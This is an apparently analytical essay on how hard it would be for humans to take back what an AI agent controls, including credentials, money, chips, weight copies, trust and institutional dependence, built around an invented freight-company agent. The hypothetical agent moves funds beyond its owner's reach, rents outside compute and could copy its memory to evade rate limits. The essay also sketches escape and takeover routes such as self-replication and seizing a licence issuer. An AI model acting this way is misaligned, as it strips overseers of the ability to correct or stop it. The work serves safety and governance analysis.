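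The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have some form of location verification. Exporters would have to tell the US government if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Location verification alone wouldn't stop a chip from running. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

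A licensing scheme would let the issuer disable a chip without having to find it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation. The owner might obtain a signed licence each month, and the chip would check the signature and stop working when the licence ran out. As with a short-lived token, the issuer could disable the chip by not renewing its licence. A chip stolen at a random point in a monthly licence would work for about 15 more days on average, and never more than a month.

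Nvidia strongly opposes building kill switches into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the United States promoted in 1993 and later abandoned. The same kinds of chip are in medical scanners and traffic systems, so one stolen signing key could do enormous damage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. A week before Reber wrote this, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip it was selling there.

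Supporters of licensing can reply that the rule need only cover data-centre chips, and that a country that relies on finding every dangerous cluster is also taking a risk. But Axios reports that the think tank itself says existing versions of the technology need hardening against determined attackers. Axios also reports that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate. Licensing would not affect chips already in use, and a misaligned system that took over the licence issuer could keep its own chips running while switching off everyone else's.

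Reporting a chip's location is a smaller step than licensing and much easier to defend. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Optional software is unlikely to find a smuggler's chips, but it weakens the claim that location reporting is unworkable. The case for licensing is stronger only where governments expect to find a chip but not be able to reach it.

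### Computers used without permission

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Most home computers are too weak to run the largest AI models, and their internet connections are far slower than the links between chips in a data centre. Even so, police action against botnets provides the best record of what happens when police try to stop someone from using machines in many countries at once.

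Emotet was one of the largest botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one operator's control. US authorities counted more than 1.6 million computers infected with it between April 2020 and January 2021. On 27 January 2021 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that forces from eight countries had taken control of the network, which used several hundred servers. German police then used those servers to send infected machines an update that removed Emotet on 25 April, without the owners having to do anything.

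Emotet was back by mid-November, less than ten months after the takedown. Criminals had reinstalled it through TrickBot, another botnet, which the police had not taken from them. Qakbot also returned after a takedown. The FBI and its partners took it over in August 2023, found about 700,000 infected computers and removed the program from them. Microsoft saw new Qakbot attacks that December, and police moved against it again in May 2025.

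In November 2025, Europol coordinated action against three criminal services and took down more than 1,025 servers. The services had compromised hundreds of thousands of computers, and many of the owners didn't know. Such operations can protect people for months, even when the network returns. However, the police had to repeat them because some of the criminals were free and still had their software. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a surviving copy of its weights and a computer to run it on.

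### When hardware can't be recovered

Humans cannot take back hardware, at least for a time, in three situations. First, it may be in a country whose government refuses to act. Other countries can then withhold spare parts and new chips, but unless they use force, they can only wait for the machines to fail. Second, nobody may know where the hardware is, which is far more plausible for 64 chips than for 100,000. Third, people may depend too heavily on the hardware's other functions to switch it off, as a hospital might. A large cluster is easy to find but more likely to have a powerful owner or many customers.

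The freight company has none of these problems with its 64 chips, which it rents from a cloud provider. The company again takes 24 hours to notice the misuse and decide to act. The provider then closes the account in 10 minutes and rents the chips to somebody else. If the agent runs on those chips, closing the account also stops its purchasing work, so the director may hesitate.

The agent may also have rented chips from a second provider. At 2.50 dollars per chip per hour, the 500,000 dollars in ether that it moved out of the company's reach would rent another 64 chips for 130 days. If that provider cooperates, the company can end the rental with a phone call as soon as it learns the provider's name. If the provider is in a country that ignores foreign court orders, the chips will probably run until the agent stops paying.

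## Copies of the model's weights

Seizing a server does not get rid of a model if somebody else has a copy of its weights. Copying weights leaves the original in place, whereas money leaves an agent's account when the agent spends it, and a chip leaves its owner's possession when police take it.

A copy also costs very little to make or keep. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. It reports that the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, which would cost about 5 million dollars at 2.50 dollars an hour. The finished file is about 65 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory stick and can be downloaded in about nine minutes over a gigabit internet connection.

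Recalling a model requires reaching every copy of its weights, because a single copy is enough to run the model and make more. No issuer can cancel all the copies at once, as it can with a key. A stolen customer list is just as hard to recall, but a model can also place orders and write software.

### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose there are n copies of a model, and people manage to delete each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is p multiplied by itself n times:

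P(no copy survives) = pⁿ

The table sets p at 0.99, so people find and delete any given copy 99 times out of 100.

| Copies (n) | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

If people have a 99% chance of deleting each copy, independently of the others, their chance of deleting all 1,000 is about one in 23,000. For an even chance of deleting them all, they would need a success rate of about 99.93% per copy. Nobody has measured this rate for model weights, and 99% seems generous when many of the holders are anonymous.

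Deletions of real copies aren't independent, which can make a recall easier or harder. If all 1,000 copies are on five hosting sites, and each site has a 99% chance of deleting everything it hosts, the chance of a complete recall rises to about 95%. But a government that refuses to cooperate could protect hundreds of copies at once. If 999 holders are certain to delete their copies and one never will, the average chance of deletion is 99.9%. Applying that average to all 1,000 copies misleadingly gives a 37% chance of a complete recall, when the true chance is zero.

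The formula also treats n as fixed, although announcing a recall gives people a reason to make new copies. Even if a recall worked, nobody could be sure it had without a complete list of the copies. In Han and Boyle's terms, people might have effective control but not justified control.

### Weights that only the developer has

Humans can most realistically recall a model's weights while the only copies are on machines the developer owns or rents. The developer then has the authority to delete them and may know where every copy is, including backups.

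Developers seldom want to delete a model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights needn't be dangerous, since the developer still decides who can load them. Researchers may also need the old model to find out what went wrong with it.

A model's weights are easier to guard because the file is large. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the developer lets out only 20 gigabytes a day, an intruder, or the model itself, would need 100 days to copy everything, which gives the developer time to notice.

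Compression weakens the protection. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights), whereas developers commonly use 16. Compressing the 2,000-gigabyte model to the same degree would cut the 100 days to about 27, but would probably reduce its quality somewhat.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

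Users soon also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Vice quotes a notice in which Meta described one GitHub user's copy as copyright infringement, and reports that the copy went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. But CyberScoop reported that the model was still easy to download through several torrents. Someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

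Meta's requests could work on a company that responds to them, but not on strangers sharing the file by torrent, so p in the formula was close to 1 for GitHub and close to 0 for the torrent users. In July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, so Meta then had little reason to pursue copies of the old model.

LLaMA leaked from a limited group of researchers to the public within days. An intelligence service that steals a model, by contrast, has good reason to keep it secret, so there may be only three copies outside the developer's control. The table's 97% doesn't apply to those copies, because the service won't delete them and the developer may not know they exist.

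### Weights published for download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who has them. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could modify the models for harm and that it would then be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, concludes that nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

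A recall would have to reach altered versions too. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants of open models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, but any change to the weights produces a different hash. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for tools that can trace where a harmful model in circulation came from. Such tools would help investigators identify copies they can already see, but not those on private computers.

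Because OpenAI couldn't correct gpt-oss after release, it tried to misuse the larger model beforehand. Using its own advanced training methods, it trained one version to comply with dangerous biology requests and another on hacking challenges. Its safety advisers concluded that neither reached the capability level OpenAI classes as "High". OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that outside experts made about the tests.

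OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did nearly as well as the modified version. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss was unlikely to add much to the biological abilities of open models. By the same reasoning, recalling every copy of gpt-oss would remove little of that ability, because people who wanted to do harm could use another model.

This reasoning is about misuse by humans. If gpt-oss had a hidden tendency to deceive its users, other models might not share it, and deleting each copy would leave one fewer that could deceive someone. Training the model to be as dangerous as possible shows what an attacker could do with it but doesn't test for a hidden goal.

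### What the law can do about copies

Terminating a licence can end someone's right to use a copy, but the file stays on their computer. Meta can terminate its Llama licences if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. To enforce this, Meta has to discover the breach, identify the user and perhaps sue. OpenAI has less power over gpt-oss because it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright permission. American courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

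US regulators have ordered companies to destroy their models. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued such an order to Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm it accused of misleading people about information gathered through a Facebook app. The order covered the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

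The second case involved Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition systems that it sold to businesses under another name, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy every model it had developed even partly from Ever users' biometric information.

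The order relied mainly on the company's word, with penalties for lying:

- Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.
- After a year it had to submit a sworn report on how it was complying with the order.
- It had to keep records that demonstrated compliance, and produce them within ten days if the FTC asked.
- The FTC could interview employees who agreed to it, and could pose as a customer without warning.

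These checks are reasonable for a company with a known address and executives who want to avoid prison. But the order didn't require an inspector to search Everalbum's servers for forgotten backups, and its deletion clause bound Everalbum and people working with it, not others who might have a copy.

In a more recent case, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai did not certify to the FTC that it had deleted them until 7 April 2026, and it later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had settled with OkCupid and its parent company and had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere in derived form. Clarifai had up to 12 years to use them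 and hasn't disclosed how long it used them.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note, and theft of a frontier model's weights, but in both cases only if someone is injured or killed. The law doesn't require developers to retrieve stolen copies or to be able to shut down a model.

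Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their largest models. The final text limited this to training runs and to models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so a developer that had published its weights would not have had to stop strangers from running them. This left a large gap, but closing it would in effect have banned publishing such models, because no developer could have shut down strangers' copies.

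### How much a surviving copy matters

Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable hardware, so people may still be able to stop a copy by finding the machine it runs on. A copy also becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

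Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

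These gaps are between the newest open models and the newest closed ones. Any particular file of weights falls further behind every time someone releases a better model. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 when OpenAI published it in August 2025. By April 2026, an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152. The margins of error are wide, but by then most people who wanted a powerful open model would have had little reason to choose gpt-oss.

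A copy of a model's weights becomes less useful against defenders as they get newer models, but it keeps its absolute capabilities, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. If a model can help someone make a weapon today, it will still be able to in ten years, even if newer models can do it better.

Whether copies of a model can still do harm depends partly on how people's defences change. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users in an update. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Those attacks stop working once users update, even if the model is never recalled. But any copy of GLM-5.3 could be used the same way on the next fix, so to protect users, Firefox's developers would have to ship fixes sooner after publishing them.

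Falling costs also make old copies easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. However, small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

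Much of that saving doesn't apply to an old copy, because people often get it by switching to a newer, smaller model that performs as well. Someone with an old copy benefits from cheaper chips and better software for running it, but not from improvements in how developers train new models. Even so, the saving can be large and sudden. On 10 March 2023, a week after the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

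A model might also spread without a human's help. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its tests of skills needed for self-replication had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Success in controlled tests doesn't mean that a model could keep copies running on the open internet, where it would need to pay for the machines and avoid detection. Still, a surviving copy in careless hands is more dangerous than an inert file, because the model might copy itself if someone runs it.

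### The freight agent's model and its memory

Nobody can take back the freight agent's base model, but the company can still end the agent's job because the agent's other parts are specific to the company. The details in the table are invented.

| Part of the agent | Who has it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Anyone who has downloaded it | Stop using it and warn other users |
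| Extra training on the company's past orders | The company, on three servers | Delete all three copies |
| Memory: two years of notes on suppliers, prices and staff | The company, and perhaps a server outside it | Delete its own copy and change any passwords in the notes |
| Accounts and credentials | The company and outside services | Cancel them |

A fresh copy of the base model contains no information about the freight company, but it may have the same fault. If it does, thousands of other businesses may be using faulty agents. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each business has to install it, and the old files will keep working for anyone who doesn't.

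The agent could continue elsewhere without smuggling out its own weights. It could send out the notes that make up its memory and have someone load them into a fresh copy of the public model. If the notes take up 3 gigabytes, a gigabit connection could transfer them in under half a minute. A limit of 20 gigabytes a day would delay the theft of a very large model by months, but it wouldn't stop this transfer.

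The new agent could also be cheap to run. A model the size of gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. At $2.50 an hour, the $500,000 in ether that the agent moved out of the company's reach would rent one such chip for nearly 23 years. One chip would do far less work than the original 64, but enough to keep writing to suppliers.

The freight company should therefore protect the agent's memory more carefully than its model. It can store the notes on a server that the agent can consult but not copy in bulk, and keep passwords with a custodian so they never appear in the notes. The new agent might still know which supplier gives discounts in March, but it would have to persuade that supplier to deal with it without the company's name or money.

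## Which holdings make a loss of control permanent

How hard a holding is to take back is a separate question from how much it contributes to a permanent loss of control. No one can recall the freight agent's base model, but the model alone can't order a tyre for the company. The agent can do far more with the key that issues new keys, even though that key takes minutes to cancel.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for grading what AI agents may do in financial firms, sorts actions into twelve classes by how reversible and consequential they are. Moving funds is in the ninth class, labeled "irreversible". The twelfth and highest class, labeled "amplifying", covers creating sub-agents and giving credentials to other agents. A firm can cancel these credentials, but the other agents may already have used them.

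In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) roughly measure how much control a system has by multiplying how often it makes decisions, how large their effects are, how many places they reach, and the share that take effect and can't be reversed in practice. Suppose the freight agent places 120 orders a day at one company, worth 500 dollars each on average. If managers approve everything unread, the agent controls 60,000 dollars of spending a day. If they check half the orders properly, it controls 30,000, even though it has the same credentials and money. By this measure, much of the agent's control comes from the managers' trust. But the measure describes control at one moment, so it can't show whether people could regain control later.

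### When it is too late to act

People may lose the ability to act long before anything looks wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer do much about them. An AI system might not take political control until years later. He gives three examples:

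- A superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers will soon release their own.
- Weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power.
- AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously.

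The confined system holds almost nothing, so a point of no return can arrive even if an AI system has acquired no position. The spread through the economy involves dependence, and the damage to public debate mostly concerns whom people believe. None of the examples requires an escaped copy or a system with its own money. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, in which case no single date marks the point of no return.

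Stix and colleagues describe an earlier stage, a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI system has the resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. Only misalignment or a malfunction is then needed for one to occur. People can still act at this stage, but closing the system's bank account doesn't end the danger if it can open another, because the definition includes what the system could obtain.

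Stix and colleagues expect most such states to end in a loss of control eventually, because every change in the system or its surroundings could cause one. As an invented example, if each change carried an independent risk of 1%, then 100 changes would carry a risk of about 63%. But if people learned enough to halve the risk after every change, the total would never exceed about 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the danger grows.

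Sienicki and Sienicki set a high standard for calling any loss of control permanent. Someone who claims permanence has to explain why every realistic way to regain control would stay closed. Showing that people have failed to regain it by a certain date isn't enough.

### The seven holdings side by side

The times in this table start when somebody decides to act. They are rough judgments from the evidence on each kind of holding.

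| Holding | Who must act | Typical time after the decision | What the system can exchange it for | What it makes harder to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The issuing service or an administrator | Seconds to 23 minutes for a known key, days to find a missing one | Data, money, more keys | Other credentials |
| Trust | Everyone who trusts the system | Hours after a visible failure, otherwise months or longer | Approvals, permissions, helpers | Anything that needs a human decision |
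| Institutional dependence | The institution's leaders | Months | Time, a larger role | Access and hardware, because cutting them stops the service |
| Money | The bank, the token's issuer or whoever has the key | Hours for a bank account, often never for tokens without an issuer | Chips, services, people's help | Hardware, because the system can rent more |
| Legal claims | The person or company that holds them, then a court | Hours to stop new orders, up to years to undo old ones | Goods, rent, a company's assets | Money and property that have passed to honest third parties |
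| Hardware | The owner or cloud provider | Seconds to hours, but months or never if it is hidden or protected | Paid work, more copies | Copies, because a running system can make more |
| Copies of the weights | Everyone with a copy | Minutes for the developer's own, never for published weights | Nothing until someone runs them | The system as a whole, because it can start again elsewhere |

Dependence is the only holding that people can never take back quickly. Trust and dependence can also prevent people from deciding to take a holding back, whereas the other holdings, such as a hidden server, make that decision harder to carry out.

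### Copies: removal is never complete

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that surviving copies could be decisive. His argument is about AI systems that can copy themselves to new computers, earn enough to pay for them, and adapt to avoid shutdown. It has four steps:

1. Somebody publishes or leaks the weights of a model that can do all this.
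2. People can't remove every copy, and one is enough for the model to spread again.
3. The copies that survive tend to be those best at surviving, so the remaining systems become harder to remove and more inclined to protect themselves.
4. If people don't react in time, these systems compete with humans for resources, and humans gradually lose control.

Segerie estimated a 60% chance of an irreversible process of this kind once systems can adapt fully, and called for a non-proliferation treaty. He did not expect the first such systems to kill everyone.

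The main objection is that a copy without money, hardware or allies has little power. One commenter on Segerie's essay made this argument, and *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a later forum question, quotes part of it. Escaped systems would have to operate at the fringes of society while people kept trying to find them and shut them down. They would also have to keep up with the leading developers on far less computing power, and the more they worked and spent, the easier they would be to detect. The commenter worried more about the millions of possibly misaligned systems that people would deploy on purpose, some for very sensitive work.

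Another commenter objected that an escaped system must sell its work for more than its computing costs, but companies selling similar work from their own AI systems would drive the price down. Suppose that renting a chip costs 2.50 dollars an hour, and that an escaped system saves a week's rent, 420 dollars, before adding another. If each chip makes a profit of 2.50 dollars an hour, the system doubles its chips every week and has more than 1,000 after ten weeks. If competition cuts the profit to 10 cents, each doubling takes 25 weeks, and the system needs nearly five years to reach the same size. By then the model would be badly out of date. These figures are invented and assume that nobody interferes.

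A participant who defended part of Segerie's case argued that AI systems of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried. But he did not claim that this alone would lead to a takeover, which would probably require much greater abilities, far more resources, or systems already in use in places such as the military.

Escaped systems that survived could still make other dangers harder to deal with. If governments paused AI development, these systems might keep improving, and one participant guessed that this could make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The original objector replied that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict escaped systems.

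That reply assumes somebody has the authority to switch them off. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether a cloud company would have the legal right to stop one on its servers, even if its administrators wanted to. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, asks who should have the power to interrupt an AI system, on what grounds, and who should be liable for a wrongful interruption. Until the answers are clear, a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to wait.

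Segerie's second step is well supported, at least for published weights. His fourth is much weaker, because a model that is impossible to eradicate can still be only a nuisance. Its copies become decisive only if they can also get the resources they need to grow.

### Dependence: powers that nobody will use

Kulveit and colleagues make the dependence argument about whole societies. A version for a single institution has five steps:

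1. Almost every revocation needs someone with authority to decide on it.
2. The more an institution depends on a system, the more it loses by stopping it.
3. Leaders won't stop a system if that loss seems worse than the danger.
4. Dependence grows with use, so the loss grows too.
5. Eventually the leaders have every formal power over the system and never use it.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, applies the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. A manager who signs off on a decision has formal authority, but a system that chooses which options the manager sees may have the real authority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous expert who expects people to depend on a system so critically that they can't "just turn it off" and diagnose the problem.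 This is only one person's opinion, but it describes the fifth step exactly.

The fourth step is plausible because staff build their routines around a system they use. Shu and Wei write this as

m(t+1) = m(t) + δ × s(t)

where m is how closely the rest of the organisation fits the system, s is the share of tasks it does, and δ (delta) is a positive constant. A share can't be negative, so m can never fall in this equation, even if the organisation stops using the system. The equation therefore assumes that dependence lasts and can't be evidence for it.

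One good objection is that leaders can stop a system without losing the service if they can replace it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Another is that leaders may accept losses in a crisis that they would otherwise refuse. OpenAI, for example, halted training of its most capable models in the middle of a commercial race. *Behavioural feasible set* also assumes that an organisation can ultimately revise its own limits on what it delegates.

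Substitution changes the supplier but leaves the institution dependent on AI, so it works only if the new system is sound. Emergency action has a different weakness, which is that the institution has to hold out until a replacement arrives. The freight company needs 60 essential orders a day, and its two buyers can place 20, so it falls 40 short. If its stocks can cover 400 missing orders, it can manage for 10 days. But its former buyers need a month to return, so the director would probably switch the agent back on in the second week. To last 30 days, the company would need stocks to cover 1,200 missing orders. Emergency action can end dependence only if

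endurance > replacement time

where endurance is how long the institution can tolerate the reduced service.

The dependence argument is therefore strong for an institution that has let its fallbacks decay, but weak for one that practises working without the system. It is also stronger when the fault is hidden, because leaders won't take emergency action unless they know there is an emergency.

### Exchange: buying what nobody can take back

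Stix and colleagues' definition of vulnerability includes resources that a system could acquire, and Shu and Wei want to restrict a system's power to expand itself. Both concerns support an argument about exchange, although neither paper sets it out in these steps:

1. A system has something that people can revoke, such as a bank balance.
2. It exchanges this for something else before they revoke it.
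3. People can't revoke what it gets.
4. What it gets is enough, perhaps together with its other holdings, to stop people from regaining control.
5. People's power over the original holding therefore doesn't protect them.

Shu and Wei would keep AI systems from directly controlling "critical resources", which include computing clusters, privileged credentials, capital accounts and trusted communication channels. They would also bar AI systems from making irreversible decisions and limit how fast a system can add to its own permissions and abilities without outside approval. They present a theorem that humans stay in control under these three conditions.

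The proof has a gap, because a limit on how fast holdings grow doesn't limit their total. A system allowed to add one permission a month without approval could have 120 more after ten years. To guarantee the theorem's conclusion, people would have to cap the total or require approval for every addition.

The exchange argument is weakest at its fourth step. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. Humans may never recover the freight agent's $500,000 in ether, but that sum wouldn't buy enough to hold off a government. Most exchanges also need a seller, who can refuse, take three days to check the customer, or call the police.

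An AI system may not have to get everything at once, because each thing it gets can make the next one easier to get. It might use a key to get money, the money to rent chips, and the chips to do paid work. People who approve each step separately may see nothing alarming.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a partial remedy, a program that considers an agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the program treats any later action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible and asks a human for approval first. They applied it to recordings of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have asked for approval in all 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. A simpler rule, which considered only whether each action read or wrote something, would have asked in 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the program's requests for approval totaled 1,904,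 only nine more than the simpler rule's.

This evidence is narrow. All 11 extra cases depend on treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data, and recordings can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. But the test suggests that a company could watch for one kind of exchange without overwhelming its staff with requests.

### Leaving the freight agent one holding

Suppose the freight company revokes everything its agent holds except one thing, and assume for now that it can even delete every copy of the base model in the world. The entries in the table come from reasoning about an invented company, not from measurement.

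| Only holding left | What could regrow | How | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nothing | No system is running that could use the key | Never, unless someone else finds the key |
| Trust | A similar agent with wide permissions | Managers ask for a replacement and approve its orders unread | Two months or more |
| Institutional dependence | A similar agent with most of the old one's holdings | The company can't place 100 of its 120 daily orders any other way | About two months |
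| Money | Nothing | No system is running that could spend it | Never, unless a human helper has the key |
| Legal claims | A little money and property | People at the two companies the agent directed carry on for their own benefit | Months |
| Hardware | Nothing | The cloud provider rents the chips to another customer | Never |
| Copies of the weights | The agent, without its memory or its position | Someone loads a copy onto a rented chip | Hours |

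Most holdings are useless without a running system. Access can let a system do enormous damage within hours, but it is harmless once no system is left to use it. Copies and dependence still matter after a shutdown, because a copy preserves the agent, and a company that depends on the agent's work will give that work to the next system it can find.

The company can't delete the public copies of the model, so anything else it fails to revoke will remain alongside them. The same is true of any agent built on published weights, so pairs of holdings matter more than single ones.

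### Dangerous pairs

Seven holdings make 21 pairs. A few of these pairs are much worse than the two holdings separately, because each holding supplies what the other lacks, but most are not.

A copy of an AI system that earns enough to pay for its chip can run indefinitely, whereas a copy that relies on savings can run only until they are spent. One chip at 2.50 dollars an hour costs about 21,900 dollars a year. A copy with an income could be running within hours of someone starting it, and its growth would then depend on its profit. People could still stop it by finding the chip or cutting off the payments, but they would have to know that it existed.

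**Copies with dependence.** The company badly needs a new agent and can have one on the same model in a week. An administrator who spends five minutes on each of the 40 credentials can reissue them all in under three and a half hours. The agent could have most of its old position back in eight days without acting to regain it.

**Dependence and trust** could together last for years, because each blocks the remedy for the other. This pair doesn't require the same model or any plan by the system. A company can usually escape dependence by deciding that the danger justifies the cost, but managers who trust the agent see no danger. Skilled people who check the work can usually correct misplaced trust, but the company no longer employs enough of them. It would grow less able to regain control as its former buyers retired.

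If someone ran a copy of the model and gave it the key that issues new keys, it could create 40 new credentials within minutes. This pair of holdings allows the fastest regrowth of any, but that regrowth is also the easiest to prevent, because the company only has to cancel one key beforehand.

### What would change the ranking

On this reasoning, in the freight company's case, dependence contributes most to a permanent loss of control, especially when combined with trust. Copies come next because they let the agent return. Money, legal claims, hardware and access matter mainly for what the agent can get with them before the company takes them back. Three changes could alter this order.

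Copies and exchange would matter more for a more capable system. Even the commenter who dismissed escaped systems of human ability thought that superintelligent ones could survive and would be terrible. Speed also matters. In the earlier example, the company blocked its agent's bank account after 26 hours. This was soon enough only because the second cloud provider took 72 hours to check new customers. If the agent had found a provider that took one hour, it would have had 25 hours to spend the money.

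Dependence would be even more dangerous if the available replacements had the same fault. Suppose three alternative models each have a 10% chance of the fault. The chance that all three have it is 0.1% if these chances are independent, but could be as high as 10% if the fault comes from a training method that all three developers use. The company might then delete every copy of the original, switch models three times, and still have a misaligned agent.

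Disagreement between governments could move hardware from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. A data centre is easy to find and switch off unless the local government protects it, in which case any copies of the system there could keep running. One participant in the discussion of Segerie's essay expected some countries to adopt looser rules on AI chips to attract talent from stricter ones. A government might also refuse to act because its own ministries relied on the system, which would protect the system's hardware and copies from everyone else.
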